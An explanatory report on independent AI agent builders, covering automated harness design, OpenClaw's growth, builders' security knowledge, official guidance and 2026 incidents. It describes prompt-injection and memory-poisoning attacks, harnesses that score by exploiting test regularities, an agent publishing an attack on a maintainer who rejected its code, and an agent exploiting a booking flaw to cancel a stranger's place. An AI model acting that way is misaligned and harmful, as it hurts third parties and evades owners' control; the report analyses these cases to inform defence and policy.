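In all these channels, a person still has to adapt what she finds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a strong model can do this work by designing a harness for a weaker one.

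They ran the strong model, the "builder", in a commercial programming tool and gave it a page of instructions, an example of how to call the weaker model, and 195 sample questions with answers. The builder could write any software around the weaker model, try this "harness" on the samples, examine the mistakes and revise it. A person then ran the finished harness once on 3,900 hidden questions from four tests of reasoning about what other people believe or want. An example of such reasoning is predicting where a man will look for something his wife moved while he was out.

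Of the 72 runs, 57 used GPT-5.4-mini as the weaker model. Without a harness, it answered 48.8% of the questions correctly. With one, it averaged 76.3%, and all 57 harnesses raised its score. GPT-5.5 wrote the best harness, which reached 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness. The next table gives the average for some of the builders.

| Who designed the harness for GPT-5.4-mini | Correct answers (%) |
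|---|---|
| Nobody | 48.8 |
| Grok-0.1 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra-high reasoning effort | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 |
| Human researchers | 93.9 |

Two of the study's authors had helped design the harness in the last row specifically for questions of this type. Specialists still beat the best automatic result, but by less than three points.

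The choice of builder mattered far more than the programming tool it used. Builders that tested their harness more often did not produce noticeably better ones, but Claude Opus 4.7 improved steadily when it had more time to reason. Qian and colleagues conclude that the quality of a builder's ideas about the task limits the result more than the amount of feedback does. Having good ideas about a task sounds much like the judgement that human builders acquire through practice.

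However, the scores exaggerate what the weaker model could do. In the best run, ordinary code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without consulting GPT-5.4-mini. In one of Claude Opus 4.7's runs, code or rules answered every question and scored 87.9%. The builders had noticed regularities in the tests and written programs to exploit them. Qian and colleagues consider this a fair part of the ability they were measuring, and it would be valuable for routine office work. It is less reassuring for a job like the bookkeeper's insurance errand, where the next email may not resemble any of the samples. In addition, the weaker model only answered questions, while an agent has to act over many steps.

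Automatic design can also lower a model's performance. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model, the average rose from 76.1% to 87.1%, but nearly all of the gain came from one of the four tests. In nine of twenty comparisons, the harness made the model worse at a test, usually one it had already handled well.

Barbaste and colleagues cite some evidence from real agent work. A system by Lin and others starts with a harness that has only a command line and revises it automatically. The system scored 71.9% on a standard set of software repairs, and the finished harness also worked with other families of models. Software repairs also come with tests, so this result does not show how well models would design harnesses for work that nobody can grade.

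### Whether "skill" is still the right word

In Qian and colleagues' experiment, models did the design work and most of the testing. People chose the task, supplied 195 correct answers, decided how to score the result, and barred the builder from searching the internet or opening other folders.

Matt Schlicht created Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in much the same way. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that he told an OpenClaw agent to build it, and that by his own account he wrote no code and only "had a vision for the technical architecture". Moltbook is a website, not an agent, but someone could also tell an agent to build a harness.

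Making a good harness still takes skill, but a person may now own an effective agent that she could neither have written nor repaired. At the extra-high setting, Claude Opus 4.7's harnesses averaged roughly 1,000 to 1,300 lines of code, which most people who asked for one would never read. The owner still has to say exactly what she wants, collect examples with known answers and notice when a result is wrong. These abilities are easy to overlook because they don't look like programming. The 195 answers in the experiment came from published tests, whereas the bookkeeper would have to produce hers by hand.

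If the model supplies the skill, the provider of a rented model can see requests for harnesses and could refuse dangerous ones. But GPT-5.4-mini raised its own score by 19 points, so a builder does not need the strongest model available. Once open-weight models can do the same for a wide range of tasks, providers will largely lose the chance to see and refuse these requests.

### From Truth Terminal to ElizaOS

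In two cases, one person's experiment turned into software for everyone. The earlier began in June 2024 with Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the artist Andy Ayrey that posted absurd and provocative messages on Twitter. According to Hu, Liu and Rong, it obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its fans launched a cryptocurrency whose paper value peaked at $1 billion.

Other developers then built ElizaOS, an open-source framework that let anyone make an agent that held its own cryptocurrency and ran its own social media accounts. Virtuals Protocol followed with a low-code toolkit. Thousands of these agents appeared, and by December 2024 the market value of their tokens had reached $10 billion.

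Truth Terminal mainly spread an idea and the prospect of money, while newcomers got their code from ElizaOS. Each step required less of them than the one before. The $10 billion measures speculation and gives almost no indication of how many people could build an agent. The agents' independence is also easy to overstate. One person interviewed by Hu, Liu and Rong pointed out that the models and the logic connecting them do not run on the blockchain, which leaves them open to control by ordinary companies.

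### OpenClaw from personal project to foundation

OpenClaw spread faster because it was both a finished agent and a framework almost from the start. Its Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, had already spent 13 years building a company. Willison traced the project's names through its public code history, which begins on 24 November 2025 with Warelay, a program for passing on WhatsApp messages. By 3 December it had become a gateway between WhatsApp and AI agents, and on 19 December Steinberger began calling it a personal AI assistant. A trademark dispute over a name that resembled Anthropic's Claude led to further name changes, and the project became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026.

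Willison's figures for OpenClaw's early growth are the most reliable because they come from public records on GitHub, which hosts the code. Around the end of January, 114,000 accounts had starred (bookmarked) the project. By 15 February, it had 196,000 stars, and 600 people had contributed code. That weekend, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. On his website, steipete, he called OpenClaw his "playground project" and said that a foundation would take it over. He did not want to turn it into a large company.

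Volunteers kept OpenClaw going for some time, and *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) describes their difficulty in keeping up with demand. In July 2026 OpenClaw announced that it had become an American non-profit with a full-time staff. Its donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan, and Microsoft and NVIDIA have based products on its software. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reports that 933 people contributed to the 30 August version, 569 of them for the first time. Red Hat, a large open-source software company, became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*), and new versions were still coming out in October.

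Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions, but he now also leads a team inside OpenAI. The best-known project by an independent builder thus stayed independent for less than three months. This makes it partly easier to introduce norms, because a foundation with staff and sponsors can change the default settings for a very large number of users. It has no such influence over people who copy and alter the code.

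The July announcement also claimed that 4.5 million "new claws" were "being born every week", but it did not define a new claw. At that rate there would be more than 200 million after a year, so the figure probably includes repeated installations or several agents per user. It is not a sound measure of how many people use OpenClaw.

### How many independent builders there are

The most familiar figures do not measure how many people build agents. Starring a project on GitHub takes one click, and installing an agent makes someone an operator rather than a builder. A custom chatbot is often only saved instructions for a chat service and cannot take actions. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week, but one person can register any number of them.

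Code contributions give a closer estimate of the number of builders. The 933 people who worked on OpenClaw 2.0 could all change an agent's software, or at least get a model to do it for them. But that count includes people who work for the foundation or for companies such as Red Hat and Tencent, and it may include others who fixed a single fault without ever building an agent of their own. It also leaves out builders who never send code back, like the bookkeeper. Nearly 30,000 people had signed up for OpenClaw's events by July, but many of them were presumably there to watch.

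These figures suggest that at least several thousand people build agents independently, and more likely tens of thousands or more, since OpenClaw is only one of many projects. This is a rough estimate based on the visible members of one community, and it could easily be too low by a factor of ten. If writing a page of instructions for an agent counts as building one, the number could run into the millions, and most of those people would not think of themselves as builders. A course or register for ten thousand programmers is manageable, but one for several million people who have never opened a code file would have to look very different.

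## What independent builders know about safety, and what training could change

Training mainly corrects mistakes that come from ignorance, so its value depends on what builders already know. The most direct evidence of what they know is Zhang and colleagues' June 2026 interview study of 28 developers in China.

The researchers advertised mainly on the Chinese social platforms Rednote and WeChat, and 80 people answered a screening survey. They excluded company and startup developers, and people whose product was not really an agent. They invited 28 people, who all took part and received 360 yuan (about $50) each. Twenty-two were 35 or younger. Eight were students, and the others included engineers, researchers and teachers. Only one had a background in security or privacy. Thirteen had written their own software or connected directly to a model, while eight used low-code platforms.

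The interviews were video calls that lasted 40 minutes on average. Each builder discussed specific agents they had built. The interviewers began with open questions about what might go wrong and named attacks such as prompt injection only later, to avoid suggesting answers. Recruitment ran from May to July. The paper came out on 2 June 2026, so this must have been in 2025 or earlier, before OpenClaw existed. Some of the builders may know more about prompt injection now.

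### What the builders knew and did

The builders worried mostly about harm that a user would notice, and thought much less about attackers. One feared that a teaching agent would give wrong answers, and another that a child would ask a reading companion how to make a bomb. Sixteen saw themselves as their users' peers and their work as a passion or an experiment.

| What the builders reported | Number out of 28 |
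|---|---|
| Raised prompt injection unprompted | 1 |
| Recognised that people could attack an agent, for example with crafted prompts | 8 |
| Did not know of attacks such as model evasion (inputs designed to fool a model), even when the interviewer named them | 11 |
| Rarely read formal documents, such as privacy policies, before connecting an outside service | 21 |
| Sent user data to outside services or stored it unencrypted | 13 |
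| Made their own safeguards by hand | 13 |
| Put off security and privacy work | 9 |
| Said their products received little or no legal audit | 11 |

Only one of the 28 builders brought up prompt injection, comparing it to older attacks on databases. Another had seen it happen when a viewer typed a comment telling a digital presenter that it was now a cat and should meow 100 times, and the presenter did. That viewer was talking to the agent directly. The bookkeeper faces a less obvious danger, because the hostile text would arrive in an email that she may never open herself.

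The figure of 13 for user data covers both sending the data to a rented model and storing it unencrypted. Anyone who builds on a rented model has to send it data, as the bookkeeper's assistant does with every email it reads. Storing the data unencrypted is a choice, and a clearly careless one, but the paper gives no separate count for it.

Not reading the documents is also understandable. One builder said she would need the service whether she read them or not. Thirteen described the platforms as opaque, so reading might not have told them much. But it leaves users worse off, because a builder who doesn't know where their data goes can't tell them.

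These builders generally showed some concern for safety. Twenty-one took precautions at the design stage, such as collecting less data or choosing a provider they trusted. Ten made their agents follow fixed steps to keep them reliable, and 17 put notices or consent forms into their products. But they consistently left out formal checks, such as risk assessments or automated security tests. Six added no server-side controls of their own because they assumed a reputable service was already secure.

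Some relied on personal trust instead. One told users that the administrators could technically read their chats, and promised to avoid doing so whenever possible. The users were generally satisfied. The promise acted as a norm, but a weak one, because users couldn't tell if somebody broke it.

### Motives, resources and rules

Zhang and colleagues sort the obstacles into three groups. The first is motivation. Eight builders were indifferent to privacy, usually because they thought their users were too. Many wanted a working product and some customers before they spent time on security, which they considered unnecessary for a small project. Ten thought responsibility lay partly with others, such as the platforms or the users, while the platforms' agreements assigned most of the liability to the builders.

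The second group concerns resources. Nine builders mentioned a lack of time, money or computing power, and many wanted tools they could add with a single call from their code. The third concerns rules. The builders found Chinese law too vague to act on, and one compared it unfavourably with European data protection law, which spells out what a developer has to do. The 11 builders whose products received little or no audit mostly shared them in chat groups and similar communities, outside the official app stores.

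Several builders asked for more regulation, mainly of the platforms. One thought independent builders needed it too, because they work too fast to consider privacy and their customers have nowhere to complain. At least some builders, then, don't seem to regard oversight as an imposition, though people who volunteer for an interview about their work may be unusually open to it.

That is one of several limits on the study. Volunteers are probably more engaged than other builders, so the average builder may know less. All the participants came from one country, with its own laws and habits of trust. The researchers relied on what people said about their agents and did not inspect the agents. The questions covered security and privacy, so the answers give little evidence of whether builders test for ordinary mistakes, such as an agent cancelling the wrong policy. The sample is also small. Even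 in a random sample of 28, a count of one would be compatible with a true share of up to about 18%.

The study also did not interview a comparison group from large companies. It relies on earlier research for comparison, and describes that research inconsistently. Its literature review reports low security awareness among people who work on machine learning, while its discussion describes them as broadly aware of threats. The study therefore shows gaps in what these 28 people knew, but it is poor evidence that independent builders know less than professionals do.

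### Not knowing, not caring and not being able to afford it

Suppose the bookkeeper's AI assistant can write to any address. She may not know that a stranger could exploit this by email. She may know but think that nobody would bother to attack her. Or she may want to fix it but not have time. The assistant looks the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different remedy.

Training works best on the first, but it can't teach a builder to make a model immune to prompt injection. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) call the risk structural, because an attack can succeed even when the harness has no fault. A builder can learn to limit the damage, for instance with a list of permitted addresses. Making models better at telling instructions from content is a job for the companies that train them.

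Training can change some of the second. A builder who thinks her project is too small to attack might reconsider after watching her own agent give away a password. Training would probably do less for builders who are unconcerned about privacy because their users are. Their reasoning also overlooks people who are not users. The bookkeeper may not worry about the privacy of her own messages, but her mailbox also contains messages from clients who never agreed to share them.

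The third cause overlaps with the first. Zhang and colleagues report that builders made safeguards by hand largely because nobody had taught them that ready-made tools existed. Only one builder knew of software that generates a privacy policy. A lesson on free tools would therefore save builders time and make their agents safer, though it would not cover the cost of a second computer or a professional test.

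The interviews can't show which cause is most common. It is more comfortable for builders to say they had no time than to admit they didn't care, and a builder who has never heard of an attack can't say what preventing it would take. Zhang and colleagues mainly blame the lack of training, usable tools and practical guidance from platforms. This explanation fits what the builders told them, but it is also the one that reflects best on the builders.

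### How builders learn about safety

The builders picked up most of what they knew from news stories, social media, friends, AI chatbots and their own users. Users are a limited source because they complain about wrong or rude answers but seldom notice when an agent has sent their data somewhere. This is probably a large part of why the builders interviewed worried about the faults that people reported to them.

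A few builders had some formal teaching. Five drew on experience in companies, and one had learned in company training how to counter prompt injection. Another applied ethical review principles from a university course. A self-taught builder may never have had such a job or degree.

For everyone else, Zhang and colleagues propose practice environments. A platform or teacher would supply a fake mail service with malicious instructions hidden in some of the messages, and builders would connect their agents to it and see what happened. This suits the way people learn to build agents, which is largely by trying things. In an agent-building course, the exercise fits best right after the lesson in which students connect a mailbox, since that is when their agents first become dangerous. It needs no lecture on security theory, because students will understand why permissions matter when they see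 their agent forward a fake password file.

Zheng and colleagues wrote their guide for people with no technical background because most research on OpenClaw's risks is written for experts. The guide explains seven risks in plain language and gives steps to guard against each. In one example, a user asks OpenClaw to organise old emails, and the agent decides that many of them have expired and deletes them. Here an ambiguous instruction causes the harm, without any attacker.

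They also cite a safety audit by Chen and others, in which an early version of OpenClaw behaved safely 58.9% of the time overall but never when the user's intention was ambiguous. If that result holds more widely, learning to write clear instructions is a form of safety training that would also help operators who never build anything.

### Singapore's framework and its advice on OpenClaw

Singapore has published the most detailed official guidance, a framework for AI agents that its digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched in Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Raji and Bashir write in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) that it appears to be the only formal framework devoted to AI agents, with no equivalent from the European Union or the United States.

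IMDA published a revised version of its framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It asks organisations to limit risks at the outset, make particular people accountable, put technical controls in place, and prepare users for their part. Preparing users includes training staff to recognise common failures and to keep the skills an agent might otherwise replace. An independent builder has no employer to arrange this training, so she would have to adapt the framework for herself.

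Some of it adapts well. One case study describes Dayos, a software company that replaced its helpdesk system with an agent. Dayos asked three questions about each kind of request: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a solution and an engineer decides. It does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The bookkeeper could sort her assistant's jobs the same way in half an hour. Comparing quotes would go in the first group, writing to an insurer in the second, and cancelling a policy in the third.

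IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) is closer to what she needs, because it covers individuals as well as companies. It describes OpenClaw's initial settings as permissive. Unless the owner isolates it, the agent can open any file the owner's account can, including stored passwords and access keys. In a shared chat channel, it may take orders from anyone. It keeps its activity log in a temporary folder that the computer empties at each restart, so the record of an accident can disappear before anyone reads it. This description dates from May, and newer versions may differ.

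The next table sets some of the advice beside a rough estimate of what it would cost the bookkeeper.

| Advice from IMDA | What it would take at home |
|---|---|
| Run the agent on a separate device or in the cloud | A spare computer or a monthly fee, and some time to set it up |
| Use several agents with narrow jobs | No money, but more to maintain |
| Give the agent its own accounts | Little money, though her insurer's emails would still arrive in her own mailbox |
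| Enforce approvals through software, not only through written instructions | A change of settings if the harness allows it, otherwise some programming |
| Have a separate service insert passwords so that the agent never sees them | Technical knowledge that most hobbyists lack |
| Ask the agent to do forbidden things and check that the software stops it | About an hour |

The last item is the most useful for the effort it takes. A permission setting may not work, and the bookkeeper can test it by asking the assistant to open a file that should be off limits. IMDA also suggests telling OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits before it deletes anything.

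The advice includes keeping OpenClaw away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data, so following all of it would make the insurance errand nearly impossible. IMDA acknowledges this tension and asks owners to accept such risks deliberately, not because they overlooked a default setting. That standard is reasonable for a careful adult using her own data, but it works less well when the data belongs to her clients.

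IMDA recommends plug-ins with public source code, a known publisher or a verifiable origin, and suggests that users review the code. Most people who install a plug-in cannot do that, and automatic scanners are an unreliable substitute. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of 67,453 submissions to ClawHub, OpenClaw's plug-in marketplace. Of the plug-ins flagged by at least one of three scanners, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and just 0.69% were flagged by all three. Some of the flags may have been false alarms, but the absence of a warning from one scanner is still weak evidence that a plug-in is safe. The marketplace is better placed than its customers to run several scanners and investigate their disagreements.

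### OWASP's list and the American standards initiative

OWASP, a community of security specialists known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for agents on 9 December 2025, about two weeks after the start of OpenClaw's public code history. IMDA cites the list, and its framework refers readers to a longer OWASP catalogue of threats. IMDA gives memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise as common examples.

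A builder might need such a list because of attacks like memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that the agent saves as a note and acts on later. In IMDA's example, one planted note is an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report. Another is an instruction to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each note looks harmless, but together they make the agent send the data to the attacker the next time it prepares a report. Restarting the agent does not help, because the notes are still there. A builder is unlikely to think of this herself, and one page of explanation would be enough to make her check what her agent remembers.

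However, a list like OWASP's helps only builders who look for it. The Chinese builders learned mostly from other people and social media, so OWASP's work would reach them sooner through a video or a warning inside the tools they already use.

The United States started later and has moved towards technical standards. On 17 February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The main aim is for people to adopt agents with confidence. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary.

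The first steps were consultations on security and identity, which closed in March and April, and listening sessions about barriers to adoption. NIST's related work since then has included:

- two blog posts on how to identify agents and control what they may do, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October
- ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, published with two security agencies in October
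- a report in November on a May workshop about AI incidents, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says drew more than 400 participants
- a draft classification of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), also in November, on which NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December.

Most of this is groundwork. The draft classification, for example, is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. It may eventually shape the tools that independent builders use, but it offers little guidance to someone building an agent now.

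The October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), are more concrete, though they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They use "super intelligence", the American government's current term for AI. Several would suit the bookkeeper, who could give the agent only the access it needs, state the limits of each task, restrict which websites it can contact, and have a quick way to stop it. Others, such as working with external auditors, would make little sense for her.

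The document also defines "control incident" in a way that leaves out a home builder's most likely security problem. The term covers serious actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. If an attacker hijacks an agent through prompt injection, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction helps a lab learn whether its model misbehaves on its own, but a home builder has to prepare for both misbehavior and attacks, and probably for attacks first.

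### Whether training or safer settings change what builders do

Knowing about a danger does not guarantee that a builder acts on it. The closest experiments come from ordinary programming, and Zhang and colleagues summarise several. In tests of password storage, Naiakshina and others found that freelancers used outdated methods and had more misconceptions than students. A later study found that freelancers also did worse than company developers. Company training might explain the second gap, but so might hiring, so neither comparison isolates the effect of teaching.

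Danilova and others found that freelancers failed to spot familiar weaknesses in code unless a client explicitly asked them to look. This suggests that some of them knew what to look for but did not apply that knowledge until someone reminded them. Independent builders have no client to remind them. A harness could partly fill that role by showing a question at the right moment, such as whether the assistant needs to write to people outside the owner's address book.

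Safer default settings don't require the builder to remember anything. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Andreina and others on Solana, a blockchain platform, as evidence that automatic checking or configuration tools may greatly improve the security of programs that handle money. The title of that research refers to Solana's "unexpected resilience" despite its developers' difficulties with security. If agents are similar, good tools could protect people who know little about security. But suitable defaults are harder to choose for agents, because each owner needs different permissions, while a blockchain program usually does one narrow job.

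OpenClaw's default protections were weak. Zheng and colleagues report that Shan and others tried 47 attack scenarios against it and found that the built-in protections stopped 17% on average. This result doesn't show that owners would keep stronger defaults, and people who tune out approval requests may well switch off a safeguard that interrupts them ten times a day.

Zheng and colleagues offer a plug-in that applies safer settings automatically, which could save a worried beginner an evening. But it helps only people who are worried enough to install it, and they have to trust a stranger's plug-in with their security settings, which other safety advice tells them not to do. The OpenClaw foundation could avoid both problems by making the same settings the default.

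Zhang and colleagues would go further and have platforms refuse to run an agent that lacks essential protections. For example, an agent could not open a database of personal information until its builder had added a step that asks for consent. Such a block would work on builders who don't know about the protections, don't care about them or have no time to add them, if the platform supplied the missing protection ready-made. It would not affect builders who use no platform, such as the 13 in the interviews who had written their own software or connected directly to a model, and attackers can easily do the same.

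Researchers could test training and defaults directly and at modest cost. They could randomly assign some new builders an hour of practice with a mailbox containing malicious emails, others a template with strict permissions, and the rest neither. A month later, they could attack all the agents and count how many they compromised. The delay matters because a template stops protecting builders once they loosen its permissions to get a job done. The bookkeeper, for example, will eventually need to add a new insurer to the list of permitted addresses. If she understands what the list is for, she may be more likely to add the one address than to remove the whole list.

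## Harm done by independently built agents, and who is responsible

Whether builders need training or supervision depends partly on the harm their agents have already done. In a few well-described cases from 2026, agents did minor harm to strangers, and in each case several people had a chance to prevent it.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun offered the project a small change to speed it up. Willison describes the change as clearly the work of an AI. Shambaugh turned it down because matplotlib requires contributions to come from people. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him by name of bias and gatekeeping.

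In the four-part blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used GitHub's public records to reconstruct the agent's activity. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch and apologized before the stretch ended. In the following days it continued to submit code to other projects.

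Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, because he already knew that the author was an AI agent and had time to reply the same day. Even so, about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The technology site Ars Technica then retracted its article on the affair because its reporter had used AI that made up quotations from Shambaugh.

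### What the operator said, and what remains unverified

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The last post in Shambaugh's series, included in the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes the operator's account at length. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts. It switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did.

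The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, write a blog about its work and set its own reminders for nearly everything. They rarely sent it more than ten words at a time. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to its post, they told it to act more professionally and left it running.

These arrangements protected the operator's data but not the people the agent wrote to. The operator had designed a working routine for the agent, not just chosen settings, and so counts as a builder in the broad sense.

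The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to let anyone intimidate it and not to be an "asshole". The file contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The agent may have written some of it, since OpenClaw's standard version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to change it. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and defending free speech had appeared.

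Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an agent. The speed of the work and the writing style suggest that an AI wrote the post. The quick apology and the lack of further attacks make a deliberate provocation less likely. But Shambaugh has no logs beyond the GitHub activity, and an anonymous person could have invented both the account and the personality file. The statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say", though "did" is probably a slip for "did not", because the sentence stands between two denials.

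If the operator ordered the attack, it was abuse, and a course on agent safety would not have prevented it. If the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely is right, the operator was careless, and a rule that the agent must ask before publishing anything about a named person would probably have prevented the attack.

### A place on a gym waitlist

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that an agent had removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class. The agent belonged to Andrew Bird, who is head of AI at the technology company Affinda, according to Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym*. He was running OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude and had asked it to book him into a popular class.

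The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the agent's messages. The agent found that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was fourth on the waitlist for another class, asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent reported that it had tried cancelling the first person's place and that this had worked. Bird told it to reverse the change, but it could not. The gym's software checked who was making a booking or joining a list, but not who was cancelling. Bird then had the agent report the flaw to the software company.

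Reports disagree about whether Bird asked to move up before the agent cancelled the stranger's place. According to The Next Web, the cancellation came first. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, put the request first. The agent's message that Bird had moved from fourth to third reads like a reply to his request, but it doesn't prove that he asked first. The order affects how much blame he deserves. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do, but if the cancellation came first, Bird had asked only for a gym class when the agent acted.

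A third case caused more annoyance than damage. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to his text messages. The agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts.

None of the three operators seems to have been a beginner. Bird and Boyd work in technology, and MJ Rathbun's operator knew how to isolate a machine and switch between models. Three cases are too few to support a general claim, and people in technology may be more likely to talk to reporters. But a course on the basics would probably have taught these operators little they didn't know, and a setting that made their agents stop and ask would have helped more.

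### Open installations and an open database

Owners can also leave an agent open to strangers. According to Rekt News, a cryptocurrency newsletter, security researchers found hundreds of OpenClaw installations on the public internet without passwords, so anyone who found one could give it commands. One researcher obtained a user's private key in five minutes using only an email. An open installation is a hazard, but it causes harm only if someone exploits it.

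In the same month as the matplotlib dispute, the security company Wiz reported that the database behind Moltbook, the social network for agents, was open to outsiders. It held the keys that agents used to log in, so a stranger could have posted as them. The fault was in the website, which an agent had built for Matt Schlicht, and the people who registered their agents there could not have seen it from outside.

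### Who could have prevented each case

| Case | Operator | Framework author | Model provider | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun's post | Approve posts about named people, or stop the agent afterwards | Supply a personality file that the agent can't rewrite | Train the model to refuse personal attacks | The blog's host could remove the post |
| Gym waitlist | Require approval for any change to a booking | Make approval the default for actions that affect other people | Train the model not to use flaws it finds | The gym's software company could check who is cancelling |
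| 500 messages | Try the agent on one contact first | Limit how many messages it can send in an hour | Very little | Very little |
| Open installations | Set a password | Refuse to start without one | Nothing | A hosting company could warn its customers |
| Moltbook's database | Keep the agent off the site | Nothing | Train models to check security when they write a website | Schlicht could have had someone check the settings |

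No plug-in seems to have been at fault in any of these cases. A plug-in author would share the blame if, for example, the bookkeeper installed a plug-in for sorting invoices that also sent copies to its author.

In four of the five cases, OpenClaw's developers could have helped many owners with a single change. In every case, the operator could have taken a simple precaution, but each operator had to think of it alone. The gym's software company could have protected its customers from people as well as from every agent.

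The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, also assigned precautions to several parties. In advice published the day after the ABC's report, ASD (2026) told individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to approve actions that involve outside services or other people. It told companies that develop online services to check properly who is using them.

The party that could have prevented a harm may differ from the party that caused it, and from the one best able to foresee it. The gym's software company could have prevented this harm by fixing the flaw, but the stranger lost the place because Bird's agent used the flaw. Bird could hardly have guessed that a request about a gym class would lead to a stranger's cancellation. OpenClaw's developers were better able to foresee that some agent would do something of the kind, although they knew nothing about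 this gym.

What people can foresee also changes with time. Since August 2026, anyone who gives an agent a booking account has had less excuse for being surprised, because newspapers and a government agency have described what can happen.

Being easy to trace is different from being at fault, and it often determines who pays. MJ Rathbun's operator was best placed to prevent the attack but is the hardest to find. OpenClaw's developers are easy to find, so an injured person may be tempted to sue them even when the operator was mostly at fault.

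### How a negligence claim works

Negligence is the area of law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The details vary, but in most English-speaking countries the injured person has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, and damage caused by the breach.

Suppose a stranger's email hijacks the bookkeeper's assistant, which then forwards a client's bank details, and a thief empties the client's account. The client must first show that the bookkeeper owed him a duty of care. This is fairly easy, because he trusted her with his papers and she could foresee that losing them would hurt him. Someone she had never heard of, but whom the assistant happened to email, would have a harder time showing this.

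Next, the client has to show a breach, meaning that the bookkeeper took less care than a reasonable person would have. Courts weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the trouble of preventing it. A list of permitted addresses would have taken her a few minutes to add, and leaving it out looks careless when her clients' bank details were at risk.

The client also has to prove causation. If the thief already had the bank details from elsewhere, the bookkeeper's mistake made no difference. The bookkeeper might also argue that the thief's crime was the real cause. A deliberate crime by somebody else can relieve her of responsibility, but usually not when the missing precaution was meant to prevent exactly that crime.

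Finally, the client must have suffered a kind of damage the law recognises. Injury and broken property qualify. Purely financial loss qualifies only in some situations, such as when a client relies on someone's professional care, and annoyance generally doesn't qualify.

The gym-goer's claim would probably fail this last requirement, because the only loss was a place in a queue. Shambaugh would most naturally sue for defamation, which has its own rules. Harms this small rarely justify the cost of a lawsuit, so judges have had few chances to decide how careful a builder must be.

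The agent itself cannot be sued. The lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC that only a legal person can be liable. Delaney listed the possible defendants in the gym case as the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and the operator of the faulty booking system. In Delaney's view, who is liable in Australia depends largely on what the user authorised and what risks anyone could reasonably have expected. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop models.

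### Whether builders count as amateurs or professionals

Whether a builder has breached a duty depends on whom the court compares her with, and older cases about other activities suggest different answers. In *Wells v Cooper*, a 1958 English case, a visitor fell and was hurt when a door handle that the householder had fitted came off. The court asked what a reasonably competent carpenter would have done on a small household job, not what a professional working under a contract would have promised, and the householder won. In *Nettleship v Weston*, from 1971, an English court held a learner driver to the same standard as a licensed driver, although everyone in the car knew she was learning.

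Building an agent at home is like fitting the door handle, in that both are small jobs people do for themselves with tools that companies advertise to everyone. But the agent, like the car, can hurt people who never agreed to deal with a beginner. The resemblance to driving is stronger when the agent can write to strangers or holds other people's data. A court might therefore expect little of the bookkeeper if her agent sorts her own photographs, and much more if it reads her clients' letters.

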